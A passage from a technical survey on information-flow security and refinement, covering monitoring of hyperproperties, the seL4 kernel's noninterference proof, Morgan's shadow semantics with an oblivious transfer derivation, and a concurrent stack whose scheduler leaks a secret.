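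An execution monitor therefore cannot enforce noninterference exactly. If the Tuesday refuser also opens the diary but ignores what it finds, its run on the day in question can be identical to the diary reader's, so the monitor must allow both or halt both. The monitor could enforce a stricter rule that the assistant may send nothing after it opens the diary, but this would also block harmless replies. Similar rules can constrain an assistant whatever its trained policy is, as a later section explains.

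A monitor that remembers earlier runs can do more. Agrawal and Bonakdarpour (2016), in *Runtime Verification of k-Safety Hyperproperties in HyperLTL*, extended the standard definition of monitorability to hyperproperties. A requirement is monitorable if every observation can be extended to one that permanently settles whether the requirement holds. Observational determinism meets this condition because two runs that together violate it could always appear later.

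The basic algorithm that Finkbeiner describes stores every run so far and compares each new run with all of them. After 1,000 runs it has compared 499,500 pairs. Practical tools reduce the work by storing shared beginnings once and skipping comparisons that symmetry makes unnecessary.

Many requirements of the form "for every run there is another run" are unmonitorable. In *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) studied requirements in which a condition F must hold between the two runs at every step. They proved that such a requirement is unmonitorable exactly when F relates every state to at least one state but does not relate every state to itself.

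Deniability, for example, requires that for every run of the assistant there is another run that always looks the same to colleagues but always has the opposite diary bit. Every possible state has a partner that differs only in the diary bit, so no state is its own partner. By the theorem, no monitor can ever reach a verdict. However many runs the monitor has seen, the assistant may turn out to be capable of every possible trace, which would satisfy the requirement, or all its runs may later reach the same state at the same step, which would leave none with a partner and violate the requirement.

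Stucki and colleagues respond by giving the monitor some knowledge of the system. They call this gray-box monitoring, whereas black-box monitoring uses only the observed runs. Their main example is data minimization, the principle in European data protection law that a program should collect only the data it needs. When data comes from several sources, their version requires that any two different values of an input lead to different outputs for at least one choice of the other inputs.

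An auditor watches a function that takes two numbers from different sources and returns the first. It returns 1 for the inputs (1, 1) and again for (1, 2). From these runs alone, the auditor can't rule out that the second number matters when the first has some other value. The code shows that it never does, so the two runs together with the code refute data minimality. The prototype collects runs while the program is working and passes them to a static analyzer, which reasons about the code without executing it. When the analyzer is not precise enough, the monitor returns no verdict.

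Data minimality and noninterference are different requirements. An assistant that reads the diary but never uses it satisfies noninterference but violates data minimality. The four-line program satisfies data minimality but violates noninterference, because its reply depends on the diary when the calendar is empty. The simplest way to satisfy both is to remove the assistant's access to the diary.

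In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) supply the missing knowledge through generators, functions that construct possible runs for the monitor. One of their examples is initial-state opacity, which requires every run to look, from the outside, like some run that began in a public state. A black-box monitor can never report a violation, because a matching run may still appear. But if a generator constructs every run that could begin in a public state, and none matches the observed run, the violation is certain.

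The monitor may raise a false alarm if the generator omits a run that the system can produce, and it may miss real violations if the generator includes too many impossible runs. Chalupa and colleagues prove that a generator needs to reproduce only the parts of a run that the requirement mentions, which makes it easier to build. They tested the approach on several requirements, including generalized noninterference. Constructed runs also revealed violations sooner for requirements that ordinary monitors can already handle.

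### Rerunning the decision

An auditor who knows which secrets the code can leak can use the single declined meeting to tell whether it leaked one this time. If the assistant runs the original four-line program, a refusal when the shared calendar is empty means the diary lists an appointment. A colleague who knows the code and had put the chance of an appointment at one in ten can now be certain of it. If the calendar had shown an entry, the same refusal would have revealed nothing.

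Without the code, the auditor can try a controlled rerun by restoring the assistant to its state just before the reply, deleting the appointment from a copy of the diary, and presenting the same invitation again. The original run supplies one of the two traces needed to refute observational determinism, so a single rerun may be enough. If the assistant is deterministic and now accepts, the diary entry changed its reply. Exfiltration is then positive for any φ under which both versions of the diary are possible with the same calendar and invitation, as long as the reply does not count as part of A.

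The test is less conclusive for an assistant that makes random choices. Fixing the random numbers so that only the diary changes can produce a false alarm. Suppose an assistant tosses a fair coin and declines if the coin shows heads or the diary lists an appointment, but not both. With the coin fixed, changing whether the diary lists an appointment always changes the reply. Yet a colleague who cannot see the coin learns nothing from the reply, because the assistant declines half the time whatever the diary contains. To measure the leak, the auditor has to repeat the test many times with new coin tosses. Some audits of privacy in machine learning obtain many such comparisons from one training run, as the section on differential privacy explains.

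If the assistant declines again after the change, the auditor has learned only that this one change didn't affect the reply. A diary with 100 yes-or-no entries has 2¹⁰⁰ possible contents, and the assistant might react to any of them. The auditor must also be able to restore the assistant to its exact earlier state, because if it remembers earlier conversations or consults live services, its reply may change for reasons unrelated to the diary.

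## The seL4 kernel: a specification with almost no free choice

An auditor can check whether a small program keeps its secrets by reading the code, but an operating system kernel runs to thousands of lines. Proving secrecy for a short specification is easier, but because of the refinement paradox, code that refines a secure specification can still leak secrets. One solution is to remove from the specification every free choice whose outcome the low observer could see. In 2013, a team at NICTA, an Australian research center, showed that this is feasible for a real operating system kernel, seL4.

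### Roscoe's case for determinism

A. W. Roscoe made the theoretical case in the 1990s using CSP, a notation that describes a process by the events it can perform and those it can refuse. A process is nondeterministic if, after some sequence of events, it may either perform a certain event or refuse it. *Semantic models for information flow* (Lowe, 2004) restates Roscoe's definition of security, which requires the low user's view to be deterministic once the high user's events are hidden.

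Roscoe considered two kinds of attack. The low user could spy on an unsuspecting high user, or the high user could be a mole who passes messages to the low user in an agreed code. A mole needs to change what the low user sees. A deterministic low view prevents this, because if one high action led the system to perform a low event and another led it to refuse that event, the low view would contain both possibilities and so be nondeterministic.

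A deterministic view also rules out the refinement paradox. In CSP, an implementation may refuse an event only where the specification allows it to. A deterministic view never allows an event to be both performed and refused at the same point, so the implementer has no choices to remove.

Lowe gives a CSP counterpart of the toy program that may print either bit. In this specification, a low event may or may not become available, whether or not the high user acts. Some other definitions accept this specification, even though an implementer could make the event available only when the high user has acted. Roscoe's definition rejects the specification itself.

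### Threads that race

In a concurrent program, the thread scheduler settles many of the free choices while the program runs. Zdancewic and Myers illustrate the danger with three threads that write to the same low variable:

```
l = true;   ||   l = false;   ||   l = h;
```

This is like the program that may print 0, 1 or the secret, except that a scheduler makes the choice instead of the programmer. If the scheduler tends to run the third thread last, l usually ends up equal to h. Zdancewic and Myers call this a refinement attack.

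Observational determinism excludes the program, but Zdancewic and Myers still wanted to allow concurrency, so they banned races. A program must fix the order of any two accesses to the same memory location if at least one is a write. Threads may still write to different locations in any order, because Zdancewic and Myers compare the history of each location separately. They reasoned that another thread could detect the order of writes to two locations only through a race. The ban forces threads to communicate by messages instead of shared memory, which Zdancewic and Myers considered a small loss because races are usually bugs.

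Later researchers found that comparing each location's history separately is too permissive. Suppose a program writes 1 to a and then to b if the secret is 0, but to b and then to a if the secret is 1. Each location has the same history in both cases, but anyone who can watch both locations learns the secret from the order of the writes. How much free choice is safe therefore depends on what the observer can see.

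### Why seL4's first specification would not do

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it manages only threads, memory, messages, interrupts and access rights, and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. It can divide a computer into partitions and let information pass between them only along routes that the system's designer has chosen. One partition can hold an entire copy of Linux. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, assume that after startup every program outside the kernel is malicious and that all of them cooperate. The attackers know all the code and the configuration, but not the contents of the other partitions.

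An earlier project spent about 25 person-years proving that the kernel's C code refines an abstract specification, and finished in 2009. After that, anyone who proved that the specification had a property preserved by refinement knew that the C code had it too. In 2011 another group used this approach to prove integrity, the requirement that a program change only what its access rights permit, in under 10 person-months.

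Confidentiality was harder because the specification left too much open. Matichuk and Murray, in *Extensible Specifications for Automatic Re-Use of Specifications and Proofs*, explain that the specification let the kernel run any ready thread, or none. Every sensible scheduler refines this rule, but so does one that picks the next thread based on a secret. The specification also left open the order in which the kernel assigns hardware identifiers to address spaces, and the order in which it deletes access rights when a program revokes them. Such an order can leak a secret, as when a dishonest developer sorts the list of accounts according to a password.

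### The exact condition

The team needed a form of noninterference that refinement preserves. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues had developed one, called nonleakage, in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels* (2012). It applies to any partition p, any number of steps n, and any two reachable states s and t that agree on the scheduler's data and on the contents of every partition that may send information to p, directly or through others, during the next n steps. What is visible to p must then be the same after any n steps from s as after any n steps from t. The contents of all other partitions may differ in any way between s and t.

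Goguen and Meseguer's test removes the high user's commands and checks for a change. This makes little sense for seL4 because every partition may have access to the schedule and can therefore count the steps the others have taken. Nonleakage instead varies the data while keeping the number of steps the same.

The 2012 paper proves that nonleakage is equivalent to a condition on single steps, which is much easier to check. Let s and t agree on the scheduler's data and on what p sees. If the partition now running may send information to p, let them agree on its contents too. Then for every step from s to s′ and every step from t to t′, p must see the same thing in s′ and t′. Two results follow from this condition:

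1. Refinement preserves it, for the same reason that it preserves observational determinism: the condition covers every pair of steps, and an implementation can only remove steps.
2. It forbids visible free choice. Let s and t be the same state, so that they agree on everything. If one step can lead from this state to either s′ or s″, every partition must see the same thing in both.

The toy program that may print either bit therefore fails this condition, just as it fails observational determinism. Murray and colleagues accept this strictness because the finished code may settle a choice the specification leaves open by reading confidential data.

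### Two percent of the specification

The team now needed a specification of seL4 without visible free choice. A second specification written by hand would have duplicated about 98% of the first. The team would also have had to prove that the second refined the first, apply that result to thousands of existing lemmas, and update everything whenever the kernel changed.

Matichuk and Murray avoided this with an extensible specification, a single text that can serve as either the abstract or the concrete version. Their example is a small program that hands out identification numbers. The abstract version picks any number from the set of free ones. The concrete version keeps the free numbers in a list and takes the first. The extensible version has a place for extra data, such as the list, and a place for a function that narrows the set before the program picks from it. A guard checks that the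 narrowed set is not empty and contains only free numbers. If the check fails, the guard restores the full set.

The program behaves like the abstract version if the supplied function returns the whole set, and it is deterministic if the function returns only the first item on the list. The guard ensures that a theorem such as "the program returns a number that was free" holds for any supplied function, so one proof covers both versions.

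The change affected about 2% of the seL4 specification and required altering about 1,000 of the roughly 65,000 lines of existing proofs in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. This work did not yet cover the scheduler, because the team was still designing one that would preserve confidentiality.

### A fixed rota for the processor

seL4's original scheduler chose threads by priority and did not isolate partitions. If a high-priority thread in one partition was ready to run, a low-priority thread in another had to wait. A mole could therefore send a bit by working or pausing, and its accomplice could receive the bit by noticing whether it got to run.

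The new scheduler gives partitions fixed-length slices of processor time in a fixed order. Priorities matter only among threads in the same partition. If no thread in the current partition is ready, the processor idles until the slice ends, even if threads in another partition are ready. The choice of partition now depends only on the schedule, which is not secret. In the formal model the scheduler counts as a partition of its own. It may send information to all the others but receive none, because otherwise any partition could use it to pass information to any other.

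Murray and colleagues also had to prove that a switch leaves no trace of the previous partition in the processor's registers or in a page of memory that all threads share. Long system calls posed another difficulty because they can be interrupted only at certain points, and the number of points a call passes depends on its data. The model therefore treats everything a partition does between two ticks of the kernel's timer as one step, since no other partition can observe the result before the next switch.

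### Leaks that the proof exposed

In several places the C code read memory that the abstract specification did not describe, and then made a choice that user programs could see. The specification left each of these choices free, so the proof failed until the team added the missing detail. Some free choice remains, for instance in how the kernel maps hardware address-space identifiers to its own pool of them, but the proof shows that the kernel never reveals the outcome to a user program.

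Another leak surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. Access rights in seL4 are capabilities, each of which refers to an object such as a thread or a message channel. The kernel deletes an object when its last capability disappears, so a partition could delete its own capability to find out whether another partition still holds a capability to the same object. To prevent this, the team stores a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary in a container that no partition can reach. The last copy then never disappears, but nobody can remove a channel between partitions while the system is running.

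The kernel's delivery of device interrupts also failed to keep partitions apart. The theorem requires designers to switch off all interrupts except the timer, so device drivers must repeatedly check whether their device needs attention. These remedies restrict how designers set up the system. Apart from the new scheduler and one minor change to simplify verification, the 8,830 lines of C did not change.

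The project lasted 21 months and took about 51 person-months:

| Task | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Adding the partition scheduler | 2 |
| Making the specification more deterministic | 23 |
| Proving information-flow security | 26 |

Removing free choice took almost as much work as the secrecy proof itself. It still saved work overall, since Murray and colleagues estimate that a proof directly about the C code would have taken more than 25 person-years.

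### Outside the theorem

The proof covers leaks through stored data but largely leaves out timing. Two partitions that share a processor cache can affect each other's speed. A partition can also delay the next one by making a system call just before its time slice ends. Designers can flush the cache at each switch and refuse system calls near the end of a slice, but both measures reduce performance. Murray and colleagues leave it to whoever builds a particular system to balance security against performance.

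The theorem also assumes that devices cannot use direct memory access, a common feature that lets them read and write memory without going through the processor. It further assumes that the compiler, the linker, 450 lines of assembly code, the boot code, and the hardware are correct. Compilers can also add timing leaks, as a later section explains. To show why the hardware assumption matters, Murray and colleagues imagine moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel neither reads nor clears. The proof might still hold, even though partitions could pass secrets through those registers.

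The 2013 result applies to single-processor machines, and each new processor architecture needs its own verification. The guarantee therefore extends to a later version of seL4 only if the proof has been updated to match the code and platform.

### What designers give up

The first loss is abstraction, because the confidentiality proof depends on the particular scheduler and replacing it may require new proof work. The integrity proof holds for every scheduler that the original specification allows, so engineers can switch between those schedulers without redoing it. Matichuk and Murray therefore recommend proving each property for the most abstract specification that satisfies it, which is why they kept the original specification available.

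Roscoe's definition also rules out visible choices that do no harm. Lowe describes a process that chooses nondeterministically between two low events and has no high events. The process is insecure under Roscoe's definition, although there is no high user to leak anything. Adding a high user in a separate process that never communicates with the first gives a system that is also insecure under the definition. Lowe instead proposes a more detailed model that records how processes settle their choices, so that a definition of security can forbid only the choices a high user can influence.

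Those choices are not always easy to identify. Zdancewic and Myers consider two threads, one that sets l to true and one that sets it to false. Neither thread mentions a secret. But the code for one assignment may share a line of the processor's cache with data that another program uses only when a secret has a certain value. The secret then affects how fast that assignment runs, and so which write comes last. A specification that does not describe the cache cannot show that the choice is harmless.

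This is a good reason to accept the ban for a kernel that has to contain hostile programs. But a cryptographic protocol may have to send random messages over a public network, and it cannot satisfy the ban if the model represents randomness as free choice.

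## An oblivious transfer protocol derived by secrecy-preserving refinement

Developers can keep free choice in the specification, rather than ban it, and allow fewer refinements. In *The Shadow Knows* (2007), Carroll Morgan, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, worked this out for sequential programs, which execute one command at a time. He added the shadow to the usual description of a program's state. The shadow is the set of values that the secret might still have, as far as an observer can tell, and a valid refinement must not shrink it. His main example is oblivious transfer, a protocol in which one person obtains one of another's two messages without revealing which.

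### The shadow of a secret

A state in Morgan's model is a triple (v, h, H). The observer sees the variable v but not the variable h. H is the set of values that h might have, given the program's text, which the observer knows, and everything the observer has seen so far. Commands change H as follows:

- Setting v to an expression removes from H every value of h that would have given a different result. If v is set to h mod 2 and shows 1, only odd values remain.
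- Choosing v freely from a set removes the values of h for which that outcome was impossible. If the set does not depend on h, H stays the same.
- Setting h to an expression applies the expression to every member of H, so adding 1 to h turns {0, 1} into {1, 2}.
- Choosing h freely from a fixed set makes H equal to that set.
- An if statement removes the values of h that would have led to the other branch.

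A program S₂ refines a program S₁ if, from every starting state, each outcome (v, h, H₂) of S₂ has a matching outcome (v, h, H₁) of S₁ with H₁ ⊆ H₂. The implementation S₂ may produce only final values that the specification S₁ allows, and it must leave the observer at least as uncertain as the matching run of S₁ does.

Suppose that v is 0, h is 1, and the observer knows only that h is 0 or 1.

| Program | Final v | Final h | Final H |
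|---|---|---|---|
| Choose v freely from {0, 1} | 0 or 1 | 1 | {0, 1} |
| Set v to 0 | 0 | 1 | {0, 1} |
| Set v to h | 1 | 1 | {1} |

Setting v to 0 is a valid refinement of the free choice. Setting v to h passes the ordinary test, because the specification can also end with both variables equal to 1. It fails the new test because {0, 1} is not a subset of {1}, and would pass only if the observer already knew h.

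Morgan also shows how the rule relates to noninterference. Suppose a single command picks v from a set that may depend on h. The command refines the free choice exactly when that set is the same for every value of h. Of the nine implementations of the toy program, the rule therefore allows only the three that satisfy generalized noninterference.

The definition compares h even though the observer cannot see it. *How to brew-up a refinement ordering* (Morgan, 2009) explains why by starting with a simpler definition that compares only v and H. That definition would allow "set h to 0" to become "choose h from {0, 1}", since H only grows. But if a later command copies h into v, then v can end as 1, which was impossible in the original program. Comparing the three items separately also fails, so the definition must compare whole triples. For example, let h be a hidden coin toss, and compare a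 program that then sets v to h with one that sets v to 1 − h. In both programs, each variable can end as 0 or 1, and the observer always learns h. But if the next command adds h to v, the result is 0 or 2 in the first program and always 1 in the second.

### An observer with a debugger

Morgan started with a weak observer, who sees v only before and after the program runs. He also wanted developers to be able to change one part of a program without searching the rest of it for secrets, so a refinement of a fragment should stay valid inside any larger program. Refinements that mention only visible variables should stay valid too, and so should rearrangements such as regrouping commands. Equal expressions should be interchangeable. Two derivations show that these principles require a stronger observer.

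One derivation, which resembles McIver and Morgan's puzzle about the blind choice, tests whether the program "v := h; v := 0" reveals h. To detect a leak, Morgan adds a free choice of v at the end, since refining that choice into a value the observer can already know should be harmless. The choice overwrites v, so a developer may drop v := 0. The choice can then be refined to leave v unchanged, which leaves only v := h. Valid refinements never reduce the observer's uncertainty, so the original program must reveal h too. The observer must therefore remember earlier values of visible variables.

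The other derivation asks whether a program that chooses between the commands h := 0 and h := 1 reveals h.

1. Start with (h := 0 or h := 1); choose v.
2. Move the last command into both branches: (h := 0; choose v) or (h := 1; choose v).
3. Settle the visible choice differently in each branch: (h := 0; v := 0) or (h := 1; v := 1).
4. In each branch v now receives the value that h has, so write (h := 0; v := h) or (h := 1; v := h).
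5. Move the last command back out: (h := 0 or h := 1); v := h.

Here too, the result reveals h, so the observer must be able to see which branch ran. By similar reasoning, an if statement reveals its condition even when both branches do nothing.

Morgan compares this stronger observer to someone running the program in a debugger. The observer can pause between any two commands, see which command comes next and read the visible variables, but cannot pause inside a command. It therefore matters whether a choice is made within one atomic step or between two steps. If a single command chooses h from {0, 1}, the observer learns only that h is 0 or 1. If the program chooses between the commands h := 0 and h := 1, the observer sees which one ran and knows h. The two programs have the same possible initial and final values, so a model that records only those values does not distinguish them.

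The same distinction determines the meaning of Clarkson and Schneider's program that may print 0, 1 or h. If one atomic step picks from the set {0, 1, h}, h adds nothing, and the program is equivalent to a free choice between 0 and 1. If the program chooses among three print commands, an observer who sees it execute "print h" learns the secret, so the specification already leaks and the copier is a valid refinement of it.

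A developer can also declare a longer piece of code atomic. The observer then sees only the start and end of that code, but nobody may refine the code inside. Morgan presents this as a trade-off, since a developer can safely assume the weak observer only for code that nobody will refine.

### Alice, Bob and Ted

In Ronald Rivest's 1999 version of oblivious transfer, Alice has two messages, m[0] and m[1], each N bits long. Bob picks a bit c and should receive m[c]. Alice must not learn c, and Bob must learn nothing about the other message. A trusted third person, Ted, takes part only at the start and learns neither the messages nor c. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree.

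1. Ted gives Alice two random N-bit strings, r[0] and r[1]. He tosses a coin to get a bit d, gives Bob d and r[d], and leaves.
2. Bob sends Alice e = c ⊕ d.
3. Alice sends Bob f[0] = m[0] ⊕ r[e] and f[1] = m[1] ⊕ r[1 ⊕ e].
4. Bob computes f[c] ⊕ r[d], which equals m[c].

For example, let the messages be 1010 and 0111, and let Ted's strings be 0011 and 1100. Bob wants message 1, and Ted's coin gives d = 0, so Bob receives the string 0011 and sends e = 1. Alice replies with 1010 ⊕ 1100 = 0110 and 0111 ⊕ 0011 = 0100. Bob computes 0100 ⊕ 0011 = 0111, the message he wanted. Without the string 1100, he cannot decode 0110, which could stand for any four-bit message. Alice has seen e but not d, so she cannot tell whether c is 0 or 1.

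Morgan's specification is the single command m := m[c]. Nobody can execute it directly, because Alice holds the messages and Bob holds c. The derivation takes Bob's point of view, so Alice's messages and Ted's two strings are hidden and everything else is visible.

1. Before m := m[c], add commands that choose d and set e to c ⊕ d. They involve only visible variables.
2. Between these commands and m := m[c], add commands that choose r[0] and r[1] secretly and publish f[0] and f[1].
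3. At the end, add a command that sets a new visible variable r to f[c] ⊕ m. Arithmetic shows that this value equals r[d], so write r := r[d] instead.
4. Reorder the commands so that Ted's come first.
5. Replace m := m[c] with m := f[c] ⊕ r, which gives the same value.

The secrecy argument is in step 2, which relies on what Morgan calls the Encryption Lemma. The lemma permits replacing "do nothing" with "choose a hidden key, publish the encrypted secret and discard the key", provided that every secret has the same set of possible encryptions. The one-bit case follows from the shadow rules. If the secret s and the key k can each be 0 or 1, publishing s ⊕ k = 1 leaves the pairs (s, k) = (0, 1) and (1, 0), so s can still be either bit. In the protocol, the secret consists of both messages and the key consists of both of Ted's strings.

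Step 3 shows why Ted can safely give Bob one of the strings, r[d]. Bob receives r[d] at the start of the protocol, but the derivation introduces it late, as a value he could compute from f[c] and the message he is entitled to. He therefore learns nothing more from receiving it.

The rules also exclude a shortcut in which Alice sends both messages and Bob keeps the one he wants. Ordinary refinement allows this because Bob ends up with the right message. Under Morgan's definition, however, copying a hidden message into a variable that Bob can see is not a refinement of doing nothing.

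The result shows only that Bob learns no more from the protocol than from the specification. If Bob knows that the two messages are identical, he learns both, but he would also have learned both from the command m := m[c]. Alice's view needs its own derivation, with c and d hidden. The lemma also covers e, because e is c encrypted with the key d.

In *Compositional refinement in agent-based security protocols*, McIver and Morgan (2011) extended the method to loops and to several participants with different views. They used it to derive a solution to the millionaires' problem, in which two people find out who is richer without revealing their fortunes. Oblivious transfer is one of the smaller protocols nested inside that solution. The full program for the millionaires' problem has about 30 intricate lines, but McIver and Morgan could prove each layer separately.

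### What the shadow does not measure

The shadow lists possible values without their probabilities. If Ted's strings were all zeros 99 times in 100, Bob could nearly always read both messages, but the derivation would still hold because every string would remain possible. Morgan left probability as a longer-term goal. A later section on probabilistic noninterference covers the account of leakage in bits that he developed with McIver. The Encryption Lemma also requires at least as many possible keys as messages. Everyday encryption does not meet that condition because it protects long files with short keys.

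Some familiar refinements are no longer valid. A developer may not replace "choose h from {0, 1}" with "set h to 0", although narrowing a free choice is a basic form of refinement. A developer also may not insert an if statement that tests h, even if both branches do nothing.

The method protects the final value of h, whereas noninterference usually protects the initial value. Overwriting a secret key with zeros therefore counts as a loss of secrecy, even though it is normally good practice, because the observer then knows what the variable contains. Conversely, if a program publishes h and then chooses a new value for it, the shadow is full again. To protect an initial value, the programmer has to keep the original variable unchanged and work on a hidden local copy.

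### Other ways to restrict refinement

Mantel's method has two operators for preventing leaks. The first disables further events, and the second leaves enabled some of the events the designer wanted to disable. In his example, the designer wants the low event b to happen only after the low event a or the high event. The first operator allows b only after a, while the second still allows b at the start, so the designer's rule does not take effect.

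Both operators rely on an existing proof that the specification is secure. The proof includes a relation between states that the low observer cannot tell apart, and the operators treat related states alike when they disable a low event. Mantel proved that, under certain conditions, one operator disables no more than necessary and the other disables as much as is safe. His result requires the smallest such relation, and he left open how to find it efficiently.

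Mantel's operators preserve a fixed, strong security property. *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement* (Alur, Černý and Zdancewic, 2006) instead lets the specifier list the facts to protect. An implementation is acceptable if, for each of its runs, the specification has a run that looks the same to the observer and lets the observer deduce at least as much about those facts. If the specification reveals a fact, the implementation may reveal it too.

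They illustrate this with the game Battleship, in which a player asks whether a given square contains a ship. The specification stores the board as an array, while the implementation stores a list of occupied squares for each row. Both give the same answers, but in the implementation a "no" takes four internal steps if the whole row is empty and five if it is not. The refinement preserves secrecy for an observer who sees only the answers, but an observer who can count steps may learn about squares that nobody asked about.

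To prove an implementation acceptable, Alur and colleagues check two conditions. Every visible trace of the implementation must be possible in the specification, and the implementation must be able to match the specification step by step while agreeing on the protected facts. The second condition reverses the usual direction of such proofs, and it ensures that if a run of the specification leaves the observer unsure about the protected facts, the implementation has a run that does too. Existing tools can check both conditions, but an implementation can meet both only if it has exactly the same visible traces as the specification. The method therefore cannot prove that the zero printer refines the program that may print either bit, although the definition allows it.

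Fredrik Seehusen and Ketil Stølen, in work on software interaction diagrams published from 2006 on, made the two readings of free choice part of the specification. The specifier arranges the allowed traces in groups. Traces within a group are underspecification, so an implementer may remove some of them. The groups themselves represent unpredictability, so the implementation must keep at least one trace from each. If each of the toy program's four traces forms its own group, the copier is not a valid refinement. If there is instead one group for each secret, the copier is valid, but the specification does not guarantee that both outputs remain possible and so fails the secrecy policy from the start.

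### A flight map and an aircraft standard

Researchers have since applied secrecy-preserving refinement to larger systems. In *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, Kammüller adapted the shadow to models of physical infrastructure in the theorem prover Isabelle. The example is a public flight map that shows planes detouring around critical locations, so anyone watching can work out where those locations are. The secured version keeps a detouring plane's real position secret by falsely showing the plane on its normal course. Kammüller proved noninterference for this version in Isabelle.

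He then considers a refinement that adds each plane's speed, calculated from its real position, to the map. The speed does not fit the displayed course, so it reveals the detour. His theorem on secure refinement excludes this case by requiring the refined system's shadow to correspond to the original one, with no two refined shadows mapped to the same original shadow. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, they do not cover a harmless refinement that adds a secret mark for flights with important passengers. Kammüller proved on paper the general equivalence between his shadow condition and noninterference, because Isabelle's type system could not express it for all infrastructures at once.

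*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) deals with programs that run in parallel. One of its examples is the parallel counterpart of "v := h; v := 0". A thread that tries to send a message increases a counter, finds that the policy forbids the message, and decreases the counter again. The state is the same before and after the call, but another thread may have read the counter in between.

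Their method therefore requires every small step of the implementation either to change nothing that any other thread can observe or to correspond to a particular step of the specification by the same thread. In code that uses locks, usually only the step that releases the lock needs a counterpart, because other threads cannot see the data before then.

Sun and colleagues used Isabelle to verify message passing in the multicore version of ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems that divide a computer into partitions. The standard contained two leaks that researchers had already found in the single-core version. A sender could learn whether the receiver had emptied its message queue, and a partition could use another partition's ports by guessing their numbers. The revised design checks who owns each port. It also silently discards messages when a queue is full, which closes the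 first leak but makes delivery unreliable. The team also verified a sealed-bid auction in which bidders may learn the result only through a publisher. The ARINC 653 proof took four weeks, and the checks specific to security needed 48 lines, compared with 848 for the rest of the simulation proof.

However, these proofs do not allow observable nondeterminism, so the method, like the seL4 proof, rejects a specification that prints a random bit. It also leaves out timing. In the model, the scheduler chooses the next thread nondeterministically, and no secret can influence that choice.

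## A concurrent stack that leaks through its scheduler

Sun and colleagues assume that no secret can influence the scheduler. The assumption matters because secrets may already be in memory when a scheduler makes its choices. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) describes a scheduler that uses a correct stack implementation to copy a secret into a public variable. No scheduler can do this with the ideal stack that the implementation refines.

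A stack is a store in which `push` puts a value on top and `pop` removes the top value. Three threads share one that is empty at the start:

| Thread 1 | Thread 2 | Thread 3 |
|---|---|---|
| `push(0)` | `push(1)` | wait until both pushes have finished |
| `low1 = pop()` | `low2 = pop()` | `push(2)` |
| | | `high` = secret bit from an input |

The variables `low1` and `low2` are public. The scheduler chooses which thread takes each step, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far, including the value of `high`. Attiya and Enea ask whether a scheduler can make one of the public variables equal to `high` on every run.

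### The interleaving

Suppose the stack is atomic, meaning each push or pop happens in one indivisible step. If thread 1 pops before thread 3 reads the secret, `low1` is the same whether `high` is 0 or 1, so it fails to match `high` in one of the two cases. If thread 1 pops later, it cannot get the value that was pushed first, because thread 2 has either taken that value already or removed at most one of the two values above it. So `low1` cannot match `high` when `high` equals that value. The same argument applies to `low2`.

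The implementation in the example is a published stack by Yehuda Afek, Eli Gafni and Adam Morrison. It keeps the values in an array, and a shared variable called `range` holds the index of the first unused position. A pop reads `range`, then searches backwards from the position before it and takes the first value it finds. The scheduler can pause a thread between these two actions:

1. Thread 1 pushes 0 into position 0, and thread 2 pushes 1 into position 1. `range` is now 2.
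2. Both threads begin to pop. Each reads 2 from `range`, so each will start its search at position 1. The scheduler pauses them there.
3. Thread 3 pushes 2 into position 2, where neither search will look, and reads `high`.
4. If `high` is 1, the scheduler resumes thread 1 first. Thread 1 takes the 1, so `low1` is 1.
5. If `high` is 0, the scheduler resumes thread 2 first. Thread 2 takes the 1, and thread 1 finds position 1 empty and takes the 0 below it, so `low1` is 0.

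`low1` now equals `high` on every run. Either run could also happen with the atomic stack, if both pops came before `push(2)`. But then the scheduler would have to order the pops before the secret existed, so no single scheduler could produce both runs. With early pops, the atomic stack allows all four combinations of `low1` and `high`. The scheduler has kept only (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two traces of the copier.

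### Linearizability and its strong form

The usual standard of correctness for such objects is linearizability, which Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing introduced in 1990. An object is linearizable if, for every run, one can assign each operation an instant between its call and its return so that the ideal object allows the resulting sequence. The array stack meets this standard. Both pops were still in progress during `push(2)`, so one can place them before it. For programs that use an object, linearizability is equivalent to ordinary refinement of the atomic object.

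Wojciech Golab, Lisa Higham and Philipp Woelfel showed in 2011 that linearizable objects can change the probabilities of a randomized program's results, and proposed strong linearizability. It requires that the sequence of operations chosen for the beginning of a run stay fixed as the run continues, with further operations added only at the end.

The array stack fails this test at the end of step 3. By then `push(2)` has finished, so it must be in the sequence. The paused pops will return 0 and 1, so both must come before `push(2)`, and their order determines which thread gets which value. But the scheduler can still decide which thread gets which value, so either order is contradicted by some continuation.

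### Matching schedulers instead of runs

Attiya and Enea propose a stricter kind of refinement. An object O₁ strongly observationally refines an object O₂ if, for every program P and every deterministic scheduler S₁ for P with O₁, there is a deterministic scheduler S₂ for P with O₂ such that

obs(P, O₁, S₁) = obs(P, O₂, S₂)

Here obs is the set of traces possible under the scheduler, with each trace restricted to the program's own actions, such as assigning a value to `low1`. A deterministic scheduler resolves every choice inside the object but does not determine the program's inputs or coin tosses. Each scheduler therefore produces a set of traces, which is a system.

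Strong observational refinement preserves every hyperproperty. Suppose P with O₂ satisfies a hyperproperty H under every deterministic scheduler. Any such scheduler for P with O₁ produces the same system as some scheduler for P with O₂, so that system belongs to H. Each scheduler produces one system, and as in Clarkson and Schneider's repair, an implementation may lose whole systems but may not remove traces from any of them.

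The standard way to prove strong refinement is with a forward simulation, a relation between the states of the two objects that includes their initial states. Whenever O₁ takes a step from a state related to some state of O₂, O₂ must be able to match it with zero or more steps that include the same calls and returns and lead to related states again. The choice of matching steps cannot depend on what happens later, and the same restriction applies to a scheduler that imitates another one during a run. Proofs of ordinary refinement may also use backward simulations, which work back from the end of a run, so the choice of earlier steps can depend on later ones.

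Attiya and Enea proved that strong refinement is equivalent to the existence of a forward simulation, and that for an atomic specification both are equivalent to strong linearizability. Engineers can therefore verify several objects separately and then combine them, or build one verified object on top of another.

### Runs that never end

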